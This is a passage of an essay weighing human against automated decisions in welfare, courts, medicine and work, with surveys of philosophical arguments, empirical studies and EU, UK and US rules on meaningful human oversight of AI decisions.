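Susienka also thinks that handing over grave decisions harms the people who used to make them. An official who has to apply a harsh rule to someone in front of her has a reason to ask whether the rule is right. If nobody has to apply it, fewer people will ask. Robodebt gives this some support, since Colleen Taylor objected to the scheme after seeing what it did in individual cases. But her superiors ignored her, so a bad policy can continue even when people involved in it understand how serious its decisions are.

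Susienka's argument is weak where she objects that an AI system judges people by statistics about others like them, and says that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. Doctors rely on such statistics whenever they choose a treatment, and experienced judges generalise from earlier defendants. A system can also use a great deal of information about one person. She needs the narrower claim that someone should consider whether the generalisation fits the person being judged.

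Her argument also demands less than it first seems to. It requires a person to endorse the decision, but that person can consult an accurate system first. Endorsement means little, though, unless the official could refuse, and an official who sometimes refuses will sometimes be wrong where the system was right. An official who knows the system is more accurate than she is may have good reason never to refuse. She could still take the system's answer seriously, explain it and stand by it, but it is debatable whether she would be deciding.

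### Diagnosis, sentencing and changing places

Some serious decisions seem to need a human, but not all. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, compares cancer diagnosis with criminal sentencing. A patient mostly wants the diagnosis to be right and may not care whether a person or a program made it. But a defendant sentenced by a robot judge seems to lose something even if the robot is less biased and more consistent than human judges. Tasioulas argues that what is lost is reciprocity among fellow citizens, which he considers central to the rule of law. A machine has no share in human solidarity, and nobody can hold it to account in the way they could hold a judge.

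The contrast between diagnosis and sentencing is persuasive because a diagnosis states a fact about someone, while a community sentences one of its members partly to condemn what they did. A disability claim has elements of both. How far a claimant can walk is a fact, and a machine might measure it better than an official. But whether pain that comes and goes should count as being unable to work depends partly on what citizens owe one another.

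In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue for human judges on the grounds that those who judge should themselves be liable to judgement, a condition they call role-reversibility. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft could one day stand trial under the same law. This gives her a reason for humility and makes the verdict a form of self-rule instead of something an outside power imposes. By this standard, the legal system will not be ready for AI judges until AI systems can also be defendants.

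In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle. Huq (2020) had already argued in *A Right to a Human Decision* that nobody has a right to mercy, which is by definition discretionary, and that even criminal courts now show little of it. His argument works well against the claim that mercy is an individual right, but less well against the claim that a legal system should leave room for it.

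Role-reversibility applies best to juries. It applies less well to a wealthy official who may know that she will never need a disability benefit, although she could become disabled. In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) argues that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might serve those ends by other means. For example, legislators could make themselves subject to the same automated courts as everyone else. That would give them a reason to keep the system fair, but no one who could imagine being the defendant would decide the case.

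### The case for the better decision

Huq considers several possible grounds for a general right to a human decision and rejects them all, although Susienka lists him among supporters of such a right. He thinks that where a machine is suitable but flawed, people are due "a better machine decision rather than a reliably unreliable human one". He tentatively proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, made by a system that uses sound data and respects due process, privacy and equality.

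Huq disputes the claim that human decisions are better for dignity. In a busy welfare office, a powerful stranger may go through a claimant's failings, rank her in a few minutes and perhaps take a dislike to her. Some people would rather tell a machine about their failings. Huq points to users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, who found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged.

Przegalinska, in *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, similarly objects that critics of AI in organisations compare it with an idealised picture of human judgement, when real judgement takes place under quotas, hierarchies and office politics. Nevada's plan for unemployment benefits shows what human judgement may look like in practice. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), the state wanted an AI tool to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.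 The tool would analyse the hearing transcript and evidence and recommend a decision, which at least one human referee would review and sign. At that rate, a referee could get through 96 rulings in an eight-hour day, and it is hard to believe that anyone could take proper responsibility for that many people's claims.

People also judge inconsistently. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a study in which 208 American federal judges considered the same 16 imaginary cases. The judges all agreed on whether to impose a prison term in only three cases. In one case the average term was 1.1 years, but one judge recommended 15 years. A defendant sentenced by that judge could reasonably doubt that having a human decide showed them respect.

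American sentencing offers a rough real-world test. Until 2005, federal judges had to follow guidelines that worked much like a simple algorithm. The Supreme Court then made them advisory. Huq reports that differences between judges grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, so that a defendant could get six months more for being assigned a harsh judge. Some studies also found that racial disparities widened.

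Tasioulas answers in part that where several values conflict, there may be a range of reasonable decisions rather than a single best one, and some of what looks like noise may be variation within that range. Two judges might reasonably differ over whether to give a young father two years or two and a half. But one year and 15 years for the same crime can hardly both be reasonable, and even a reasonable difference matters to the person who gets the longer term. Tasioulas accepts that treating like cases alike is a serious competing value.

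### Experts and formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas and found that the formulas usually did as well or better. Later research mostly supports this. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and experts did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. Huq adds that when probation officers overrode a risk tool, they generally made its predictions less accurate.

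The best-known modern example is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail in New York City. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on several years of arrests and simulated letting it decide whom to release. They estimated that it could have cut crime, by which they mainly meant failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime.

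Like the Dane County researchers, Kleinberg and colleagues faced the problem of unobserved outcomes. Some judges were more lenient than others with similar defendants, and the researchers used this difference to estimate what would happen as stricter judges jailed more people. The method is clever, but it still simulates decisions that no court made. In Dane County, following the risk tool automatically would have imposed far more unnecessary bail than the judge did. As Przegalinska notes, untrained people predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, so a commercial formula may not be very accurate.

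A bail decision also involves more than prediction. Tasioulas objects that Kahneman and colleagues treat it as a forecast of whether the accused will abscond or reoffend, and leave out the seriousness of the charge and the effect on any dependants. If a judge releases a slightly riskier defendant because the defendant has a baby at home, that is not necessarily a mistake.

Huq's position allows for this. He defends machine decisions where there are many similar cases and good historical data, but says machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component. So he and Tasioulas disagree less about sentencing than their conclusions suggest. They disagree more about welfare and bail, where decisions involve both prediction and values.

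### Uncertainty about what is better

A machine can be more accurate only if there is a right answer to measure it against. Cox (2026) points out in *Hardwiring Hercules?* that decision-makers often don't know what they ought to do, even when they know all the facts. She calls this normative uncertainty and thinks it weakens both sides of the debate.

Suppose an official must decide whether someone who can work only in severe pain counts as able to work. She thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the strict reading of the rule is right, in which case paying the claim would be a small wrong, with a weight of 1. She gives the generous reading a 40 per cent chance, and if it is right, refusing would be a grave wrong, with a weight of, say, 10. Refusing then has an expected wrong of 0.4 × 10 = 4, and paying has an expected wrong of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. She should pay, even though she thinks the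 strict reading is more likely to be right.

If her decision letter only defends the generous reading, it won't describe how she decided. Cox argues that judicial opinions often have this problem even when the judge is honest and rational, so requiring explanations to match the real reasoning gives human judges no advantage. But a machine that applies only the more likely reading will refuse this claimant and everyone like her. Cox objects that defenders of the "better decision" assume we know what better means, or that it is enough to pick an answer in advance.

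A designer could build in both readings and their weights, but someone would still have to choose those weights and notice if they later seemed wrong. An official can change her mind after meeting a claimant, though Kahneman and colleagues would call some of that variation noise too.

### Medicine without a clinician

The accuracy argument is strongest in medicine, because doctors and patients usually agree on what counts as a correct diagnosis. In the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, the language model alone did better than the doctors who could consult it. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested a Microsoft system on difficult published cases, where it had to choose which questions to ask and which tests to order. At its most accurate setting, it diagnosed 85.5 per cent correctly. Experienced doctors averaged 20 per cent on a sample of the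 cases, but they had to work without colleagues, reference books or AI, so the gap would probably be much smaller in a real hospital.

Some systems already work without a clinician's judgement. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes and gives a result that no specialist has to interpret. In its main trial it detected about 87 per cent of patients with more than mild disease and cleared about 91 per cent of those without it. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which software from Doctronic could renew some routine prescriptions, with doctors reviewing the first 250 in each class of drug.

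Few patients are likely to feel insulted by an eye scan, and Susienka's argument does not require her to say that the scan insults them. A patient whose scan is positive then sees an eye doctor, who can discuss what losing their sight would mean and what to do about it. The machine has read the image, but a person is still responsible for the treatment decision. Her argument applies more strongly if an insurer's software refuses the treatment and nobody reads the file.

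### How it feels to be judged by a machine

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) found in two experiments with imagined legal cases that people tended to consider human judges fairer than AI judges. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave people a hearing and made decisions they could interpret. People seemed to prefer a human mainly because they believed a human would be more accurate and consider the case more thoroughly. If so, this preference could shrink as people learn that a system is accurate.

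Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 590 online workers about an algorithm that would decide who received a qualification. The workers rated the algorithm fairer when it decided in their favour, and this affected their ratings more than being told it was biased against certain groups. High satisfaction among successful claimants is therefore poor evidence that a system is fair.

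Yalcin, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Thumbs Up or Down*, compared how applicants react to decisions made by algorithms and by people. Accepted applicants felt less positive about the organisation if an algorithm had decided than if a person had. After a rejection, it made much less difference who had decided. Acceptance by a person seems to feel more like a recognition of one's own merits. This fits Susienka's view surprisingly well, since the applicants who missed having a person decide had got the outcome they wanted.

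Most of these experiments involved imagined or minor decisions, and none followed people who had waited months for a disability payment. Attitudes may also change. In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), the law professor Cary Coglianese predicts that people may come to demand machine decisions, especially where officials are perfunctory or take years. He cites eBay's automated dispute system, whose users are apparently more likely to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute. But that may be because frequent shoppers have more chances to get into disputes, and losing a parcel is much less serious than losing an income.

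People's feelings about a decision can't settle Susienka's question, because someone can be content with treatment that fails to respect them or resent a decision that was entirely respectful. But those feelings affect whether people would use a right to a human decision if they had one.

### The price of insisting on officials

Suppose 1,000 people claim a disability benefit. The AI system would get 50 claims wrong (5 per cent) and officials would get 80 wrong (8 per cent), so requiring officials to decide would mean 30 more wrong decisions.

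Much depends on the kinds of error each makes. Suppose 40 of the system's 50 errors are wrongful refusals, compared with 20 of the officials' 80, and the rest are wrongful payments. If a wrongful refusal does four times as much harm as a wrongful payment, the system causes 170 units of harm and the officials 140. The office should then prefer the officials, even without considering dignity. The choice is hard when officials make more errors of both kinds.

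A claimant could reasonably accept a risk of a wrong decision that is three percentage points higher in order to have someone hear her out, but she cannot accept that risk for the other 999. Officials are badly placed to accept it too, because they would be protecting the meaning of their own work while claimants bore the risk. An agency that keeps human decisions out of habit, without publishing the two error rates, has imposed the added risk without anyone's agreement.

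Susienka wants public deliberation to settle which decisions people should keep, and a legislature that knows the figures has the best claim to make that choice. It should hear from claimants first, since most legislators will never depend on the benefit. It could also reduce the harm from officials' mistakes by giving them more time or making their decisions easy to reverse. Some harm would remain, because back payments to a wrongly refused claimant won't undo an eviction, and a person wrongly imprisoned for a year can't get that time back.

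Public pressure for human decisions can also be misplaced. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to human decisions. Huq notes that people found defective pipes at a far lower rate than the tool had. Residents may have had good reasons to distrust the city, but recognition respect doesn't require a human to choose where to dig, because that choice doesn't involve judging a person.

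### A human decision on request

A compromise would be to let the machine decide unless someone asks for a person to decide. *The right to human decision* (2026) distinguishes three versions of the right that governments have proposed: contesting an AI decision before a human reviewer, choosing a human decision-maker instead, and excluding machines from certain decisions altogether.

Letting claimants opt out adds few errors in the disability example. If 200 of the 1,000 claimants choose an official, the officials make 16 errors and the system makes 40 on the remaining 800 claims. The total is 56, six more than if the system decided every claim, and the extra risk falls on people who chose it. This assumes that both groups' claims are equally difficult. If people with unusual conditions opt out more often, officials might do better on those claims than the system would have.

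Contesting a refusal afterwards is harder to assess. The case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, shows why it is attractive. An automated background check wrongly flagged her when she applied for housing assistance, and one conscientious person investigated and found the mistake. Huq replies that people who were wrongly flagged won't be the only ones who ask for a review. Wealth, education and confidence may be better predictors of who appeals than the strength of the case, and reviewers will sometimes believe a false story.

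Suppose 100 refused claimants ask for a review, and officials overturn 80 per cent of the wrongful refusals and 10 per cent of the correct ones. If the system wrongly refused 20 of the 100, officials correct 16 errors and make eight new ones. If it wrongly refused only five, they correct four and make nine or ten. With these figures, review reduces the number of errors only if more than about one in nine of those who ask for it were wrongly refused.

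Huq concludes that offices should focus on auditing and improving the system, because correcting one person's case leaves the fault in place for everyone else. He is right about faults that affect many people, but his approach would have been little help to Catherine Taylor, who needed somewhere to live while engineers improved the database. An office can do both, and successful challenges would show auditors where to look. Huq accepts that individual reviews may help diagnose wider problems.

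Claimants also need a real choice between the machine and an official. If an automated decision comes today and an official's takes six months, a claimant with no savings will take the automated one. In the nH Predict lawsuit, the families allege that hardly any patients appealed, although most appeals succeeded. When so few people use a right, it gives little recognition to those who don't. The office would have to tell claimants plainly about the right to a human decision, help them use it and keep enough practised officials to hear their cases.

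For most benefit claims, a request made on those terms would preserve much of what Susienka values, with a modest loss of accuracy. It is less satisfactory for prison sentences. Susienka would let people have an AI judge if they wanted one, and a defendant from a group that courts have treated badly might sensibly choose it. But the public also imposes prison sentences in its own name. Other citizens have an interest in whether one of them is willing to take responsibility for locking someone up, and the defendant can't waive that interest for them.

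## What does the law require of the people in charge?

A legislature that wants people to remain responsible for AI decisions has two main strategies, which are to give rights to the people affected and to put duties on the organisations that use the systems. A right to contest a refusal works without inspections, but only for claimants who know about it and have time to use it. Claimants who never complain can still benefit from a duty to train reviewers, but only if someone checks the training. European law combines the two strategies, while British and American law rely on a looser mixture.

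### The right not to face a purely automated decision

Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has restricted decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

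The word "solely" gives organisations an incentive to add a person at the end of an automated process. Guidance that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 is meant to prevent this. Under it, a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a low score. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the borrower would have nobody to turn to, since the bank could not explain the score and the agency would say it had not made the decision. The German court that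 referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal.

OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026) explains that a decision can be automated even if a person takes part, provided that the person has no qualitative effect on the outcome. An employer who lets software rank staff for promotion and then simply approves the ranking may be breaking the law.

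The Court did not set a threshold for "strongly", and the rate at which reviewers agree with the model cannot settle the question. As with DWP's referrals, a high rate may mean that reviewers copy the model or that the model is accurate. An office could also lower the rate by telling staff to reverse a few flags a week, which would take no judgement. A court has to ask what the reviewers could see and what they could change, as the Amsterdam court did for the Uber drivers. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that Uber lost in the cases of three of the four drivers partly because it had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result.

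### The right to an explanation

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In 2025 the Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment.

The Court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. The customer has to be able to understand the explanation, so a formula or a description of every step would not be enough. It might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation). A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

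A counterfactual explanation is a real help to someone facing a score. But software can write it and attach it to the refusal letter, so an organisation can comply without anyone asking whether the refusal was right. The organisation does not have to justify the threshold in the letter either.

Regulators have sometimes enforced these rights. In 2021 the Italian data protection authority fined the delivery companies Foodinho and Deliveroo about €2.5 million each. According to OnLabor, their software scored riders and assigned work without enough transparency or opportunity to challenge the results. The Dutch authority fined Uber far more.

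The rights may soon become weaker, because the European Parliament is considering changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. At present, if a person could have made a decision equally well, that can count against a company's claim that it needed to automate the decision. Under the proposal, that would no longer be enough by itself to defeat the claim. Employers could also refuse a worker's request for data on broader grounds, for example that the worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute.

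Turki reports a study by the European Trade Union Institute that applied the proposed rules to four cases workers or regulators had won, and concluded that Uber would have been in a stronger position. The institute works for trade unions, and rerunning old cases under new rules involves some guesswork, but the concern about evidence is sound, since Uber's drivers could challenge the company partly because they had used their right to see their data. The European Commission, which proposed the package, says it would simplify the rules and could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

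### Duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act relies mainly on duties that apply to high-risk uses, including hiring, managing workers, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. Adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a system outside the Act.

Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override a result and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system.

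A benefits office could meet most of these requirements on paper by training caseworkers, giving them an override button and naming them in a policy document, yet still allow them only two minutes for each file. The word "effectively" ought to rule this out, but OnLabor notes that it is not yet clear how organisations are to meet the requirement. The Act is more specific about some biometric identification, where two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

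Some systems are exempt from the high-risk rules because they only do preparatory work for a human decision. The exemption does not cover systems that profile individuals, so a vendor should rarely be able to claim it by describing its ranking of job applicants as preparation. A vendor that claims the exemption must document its reasons, and authorities can ask to see them.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July the EU postponed them, because technical standards were late and some countries had not set up the authorities to enforce them. *Article 113* of the amended Act now gives these dates:

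| Provision | Start date |
|---|---|
| Articles 14 and 26, for uses such as hiring, credit and benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86, the right to an explanation | 2 August 2026, on its wording |

The Commission wanted the start date to depend on whether the standards were ready, but the Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

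The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, makes a further concession for older systems, based on when the first unit of a model reached the market. If a vendor sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling that tool to private employers without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as the design does not change significantly. This gives vendors a reason to sell early and put off improvements.

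The same regulation weakened an existing duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff using AI understood it well enough. They must now take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes this as a move from a duty of result to a duty of effort. An office could therefore comply by running a training course, even if its caseworkers learned very little from it.

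Article 86 gives individuals their main right under the Act. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person thinks it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then clearly explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The person does not have to show that the decision was fully automated, so the right would help a worker whose manager briefly considers a score before dismissing them, a case Metikoš thought the Dutch ruling on Uber had left out.

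It is uncertain whether anyone can use the right yet. Article 86 should apply from the general start date of August 2026, because the postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter and Article 86 is in a later chapter. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections, so a company could argue that until December 2027 there are no high-risk systems for the right to apply to. A court will probably have to decide.

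### Platform workers and everyone else

MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026) explains the software rules in the Platform Work Directive, which protects people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close an account. Workers can ask for an explanation and a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. Platforms must also assess the effects of their systems at least every two years.

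Unusually, the directive also requires that reviewers have the authority to override the software, and it bars the platform from dismissing or disciplining them for doing so. In the earlier model of a reviewer who wants to avoid blame, this makes a wrong override less risky, so the reviewer needs less certainty before disagreeing with the machine. It does not help a reviewer with 200 suspensions to approve in a morning, who could still satisfy the rule by clicking "confirm" each time.

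EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Two days before the deadline, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) called on them to do so urgently. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reported that on deadline day the Commission urged them to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". A directive binds governments, so a courier in a country that has missed the deadline generally cannot enforce it directly against a private platform.

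Most people do not work through an app. A warehouse worker or call-centre agent is protected by the GDPR and, from 2027, the AI Act, but Aloisi and De Stefano point out that software can comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets. Some of this software is also too simple to count as AI under the Act.

The planned Quality Jobs Act could fill these gaps. The European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) asked for legislation, and in July the European Commission (2026) promised a proposal by the end of the year. It had not published one by 5 December 2026, though the commissioner responsible hoped to adopt it early that month. In *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, Angene (2026) lists algorithmic management among the Act's five priority areas but notes that the Commission had not decided the Act's legal form.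 Aloisi and De Stefano want the Act to include independent human review, a duty to suspend harmful systems and a rule that employers stay responsible for software they buy. Even a strong proposal would need the agreement of the Parliament and the member states, so it is unlikely to protect anyone soon.

### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with rules in force since February 2026. Organisations may now generally use software alone to make significant decisions, as long as they tell the people affected and let them make their case, contest the result and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, so they would cover many disability claims.

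The Act counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. It does not define "meaningful" in detail, but it requires organisations to consider how far they relied on profiling, and it allows ministers to make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

A British lender can therefore refuse an application automatically and wait for a complaint. This gives the lender less reason to pretend that someone reviewed the file, but it protects applicants only once they object, and many never do. If an applicant does object, a reviewer could meet the request by running the same data through the same model. Britain has no law specifically on AI and relies on general principles and existing regulators. Pannini and Benassi want it to require meaningful human oversight of software that manages workers.

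### American rules on jobs and health insurance

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. Ordinary discrimination law applies to employers who use AI, and some states and cities have added their own rules.

Since 2023, New York City has required employers to get an annual bias audit of certain hiring software and to notify applicants. The law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. Employers make the first judgement about whether the law covers them, and an employer who says the score is one factor among several is outside it. Researchers led by Lucas Wright checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. Some of the others may not have used such software, but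 people outside the companies could not tell.

California has a much clearer test. Under its privacy regulations, a system counts as replacing a person unless a human knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses must follow these regulations from January 2027 when they use software for significant decisions. A business that cannot meet the test must give people notice and, with some exceptions, a way to opt out.

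Health insurance rules more often name the profession of the person who must decide. In Medicare Advantage, the programme involved in the nH Predict lawsuit, a physician or other suitable health professional must review any denial made on medical grounds. Federal guidance from 2024 lets insurers use algorithms to assist with decisions, but they may not end care in a nursing facility based only on a predicted length of stay. Since 2025, California has required a qualified clinician to make denials on medical grounds. Arizona has gone further since July 2026, requiring a medical director to review each one and exercise independent medical judgement.

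A doctor can sign a denial without reviewing the case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months using a system that matched treatments to approved diagnoses, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. If the figure is right, a doctor formally made each denial, but no one can read a patient's file in that time. Arizona's rule would forbid this, but to prove a violation, an inspector would need to see how long each review took.

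### What counts as meaningful

These laws share the idea that a reviewer needs power over the result, but they differ on what else the reviewer needs.

| Rule | Power to change the result | Competence or training | Must consider other evidence | Protection for disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidance on Article 22 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not specified |
| AI Act | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Not specified |
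| Platform Work Directive | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Yes |
| UK Act of 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| California privacy rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not specified |

California and the EU guidance come closest to requiring judgement, because a reviewer who has to consider other evidence cannot just repeat the score. The Platform Work Directive deals best with the pressure on reviewers to agree. An office that followed all three would have a reviewer who could disagree, knew enough to do so and did not risk their job by doing it. That reviewer could still have too little time, because none of the rules sets a minimum for a review. The rules also don't expressly require an organisation to measure how often its reviewers catch a wrong output, which is the evidence Green wanted before an agency adopts an algorithm.

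Much depends on who has to prove what happened. Uber had the burden of proof in the Amsterdam case, whereas the families have it in the nH Predict case. An organisation that has to prove its reviewers used their judgement has a reason to record what they read, how long they took and why they agreed. If the burden is on the claimant, the organisation may be safer without those records.

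## Which criteria tell a system that extends human care from one that replaces it?

An office could give its reviewers everything that European and Californian rules require and still have nobody who cares what happens to claimants. Philosophers, computer scientists, a pope and a business school have proposed criteria that go further than the law. Each proposal covers something the others omit, but a bad system could meet the criteria in any one of them.

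### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners wanted people, not computers, to stay in control of decisions to kill. Scholars and policymakers widely accepted the principle before anyone had defined it precisely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed a definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, which they hoped would also apply to cars and hospitals.

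Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Agoraphobia can block that response, for example when someone sees a good reason to go out and help an injured stranger but cannot act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the mechanism beyond one person's mind to include software, its operators and the organisation around them. They arrive at two conditions, tracking and tracing.

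Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. A targeting system that did this would detect children at a target if and only if they were there, and would act on that information, for instance by changing the plan of attack.

A system can be accurate on past cases without tracking the relevant reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. If someone tested it on 50 wolves in snow and 50 huskies on grass, it would get all 100 right, but it would get them all wrong if the tester swapped the backgrounds. The American healthcare algorithm had a similar fault, since it responded to patients' bills when the relevant reason for extra care was how ill they were.

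The reasons a system should track may belong to someone other than its operator. A self-driving car should keep to the speed limit even if its driver is late, because the relevant reasons are those of the public authority that set the limit. Designers can also improve tracking by changing the system's surroundings. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under control in a lane that cyclists cannot enter.

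Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits but think the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do. Together they have the required understanding, but no one person has both parts of it, so the system fails the tracing condition.

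"In a position to understand" is a weak phrase, since it could cover a manager who has a manual but hasn't read it. Elsewhere, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect more. They want commanders to feel that the machine's actions are their own, and to have the training and motivation to prevent harm. Operators must also check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers must make that check possible. A caseworker who finds she cannot release a wrongly held payment should therefore report the problem before a claimant who needs the money has to.

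Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that a system can meet both conditions and still do wrong. Their example is a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. A minister could do something similar by ordering a model that finds honest claimants who are unlikely to appeal, so that the office can refuse them and save money. The model tracks the minister's reasons, and its results trace to someone who knows what it does. Bad reasons count in the commander's case, so it is hard to argue that the minister's are not the relevant moral reasons. Meaningful human control therefore ensures that someone is in charge and can take the blame, but caseworkers may no longer judge anything, because the system could extend the minister's judgement by replacing all of theirs.

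### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, concentrate on the person who watches over a system and can step in. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power: the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
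- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including what might go wrong and how to prevent it.
- Self-control: the overseer can decide on any available course of action and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to do the job properly.

A broken stop button gives an overseer no causal power, and neither does a comment box whose contents everyone ignores. Sterz and colleagues call these pseudo-options. A working button that halts an entire factory is a real option, even if pressing it is unattractive. An overseer's self-control can fail without any fault in their character, because watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles may be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. As an example of bad intentions, Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist overseer of university admissions who overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This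 overseer makes the process worse, despite having a working button and the knowledge to use it.

Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. So an employer who allows too little time for anyone to understand a file also removes a ground for blaming the reviewer. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, participants without a meaningful choice felt they knew less and contributed less to the crash, which fits the first two conditions.

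The conditions are a matter of degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough. They list 16 factors that help or hinder overseers, several of which employers control. One is role conflict; for example, a personnel manager may have to invite only the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the software that ranks them. If the only remedy is to invite people who look weaker on paper, she cannot fully do both jobs. Employers can separate the roles and make the work more satisfying. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating work could encourage good intentions, although designers may be unable to stop someone who means harm.

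For one of the listed aids, Sterz and colleagues suggest that software could pick out which outputs a person should review, for example by exempting evaluations of job applicants that were obviously fair. This gives the overseer more time for the rest. But the overseer then depends on a second system, and won't see the unfair evaluations it exempts by mistake.

A system could meet all four conditions because its operators have defined risk too narrowly. In a care home, for example, robots might wash, feed and lift the residents while a conscientious nurse watches from a control room. She sees every fall, understands every alarm and can stop any machine. The residents are safe, but they may go for days without anyone sitting beside them. The system would still meet the conditions if its operators had not counted loneliness as a risk.

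### Pope Leo's encyclical

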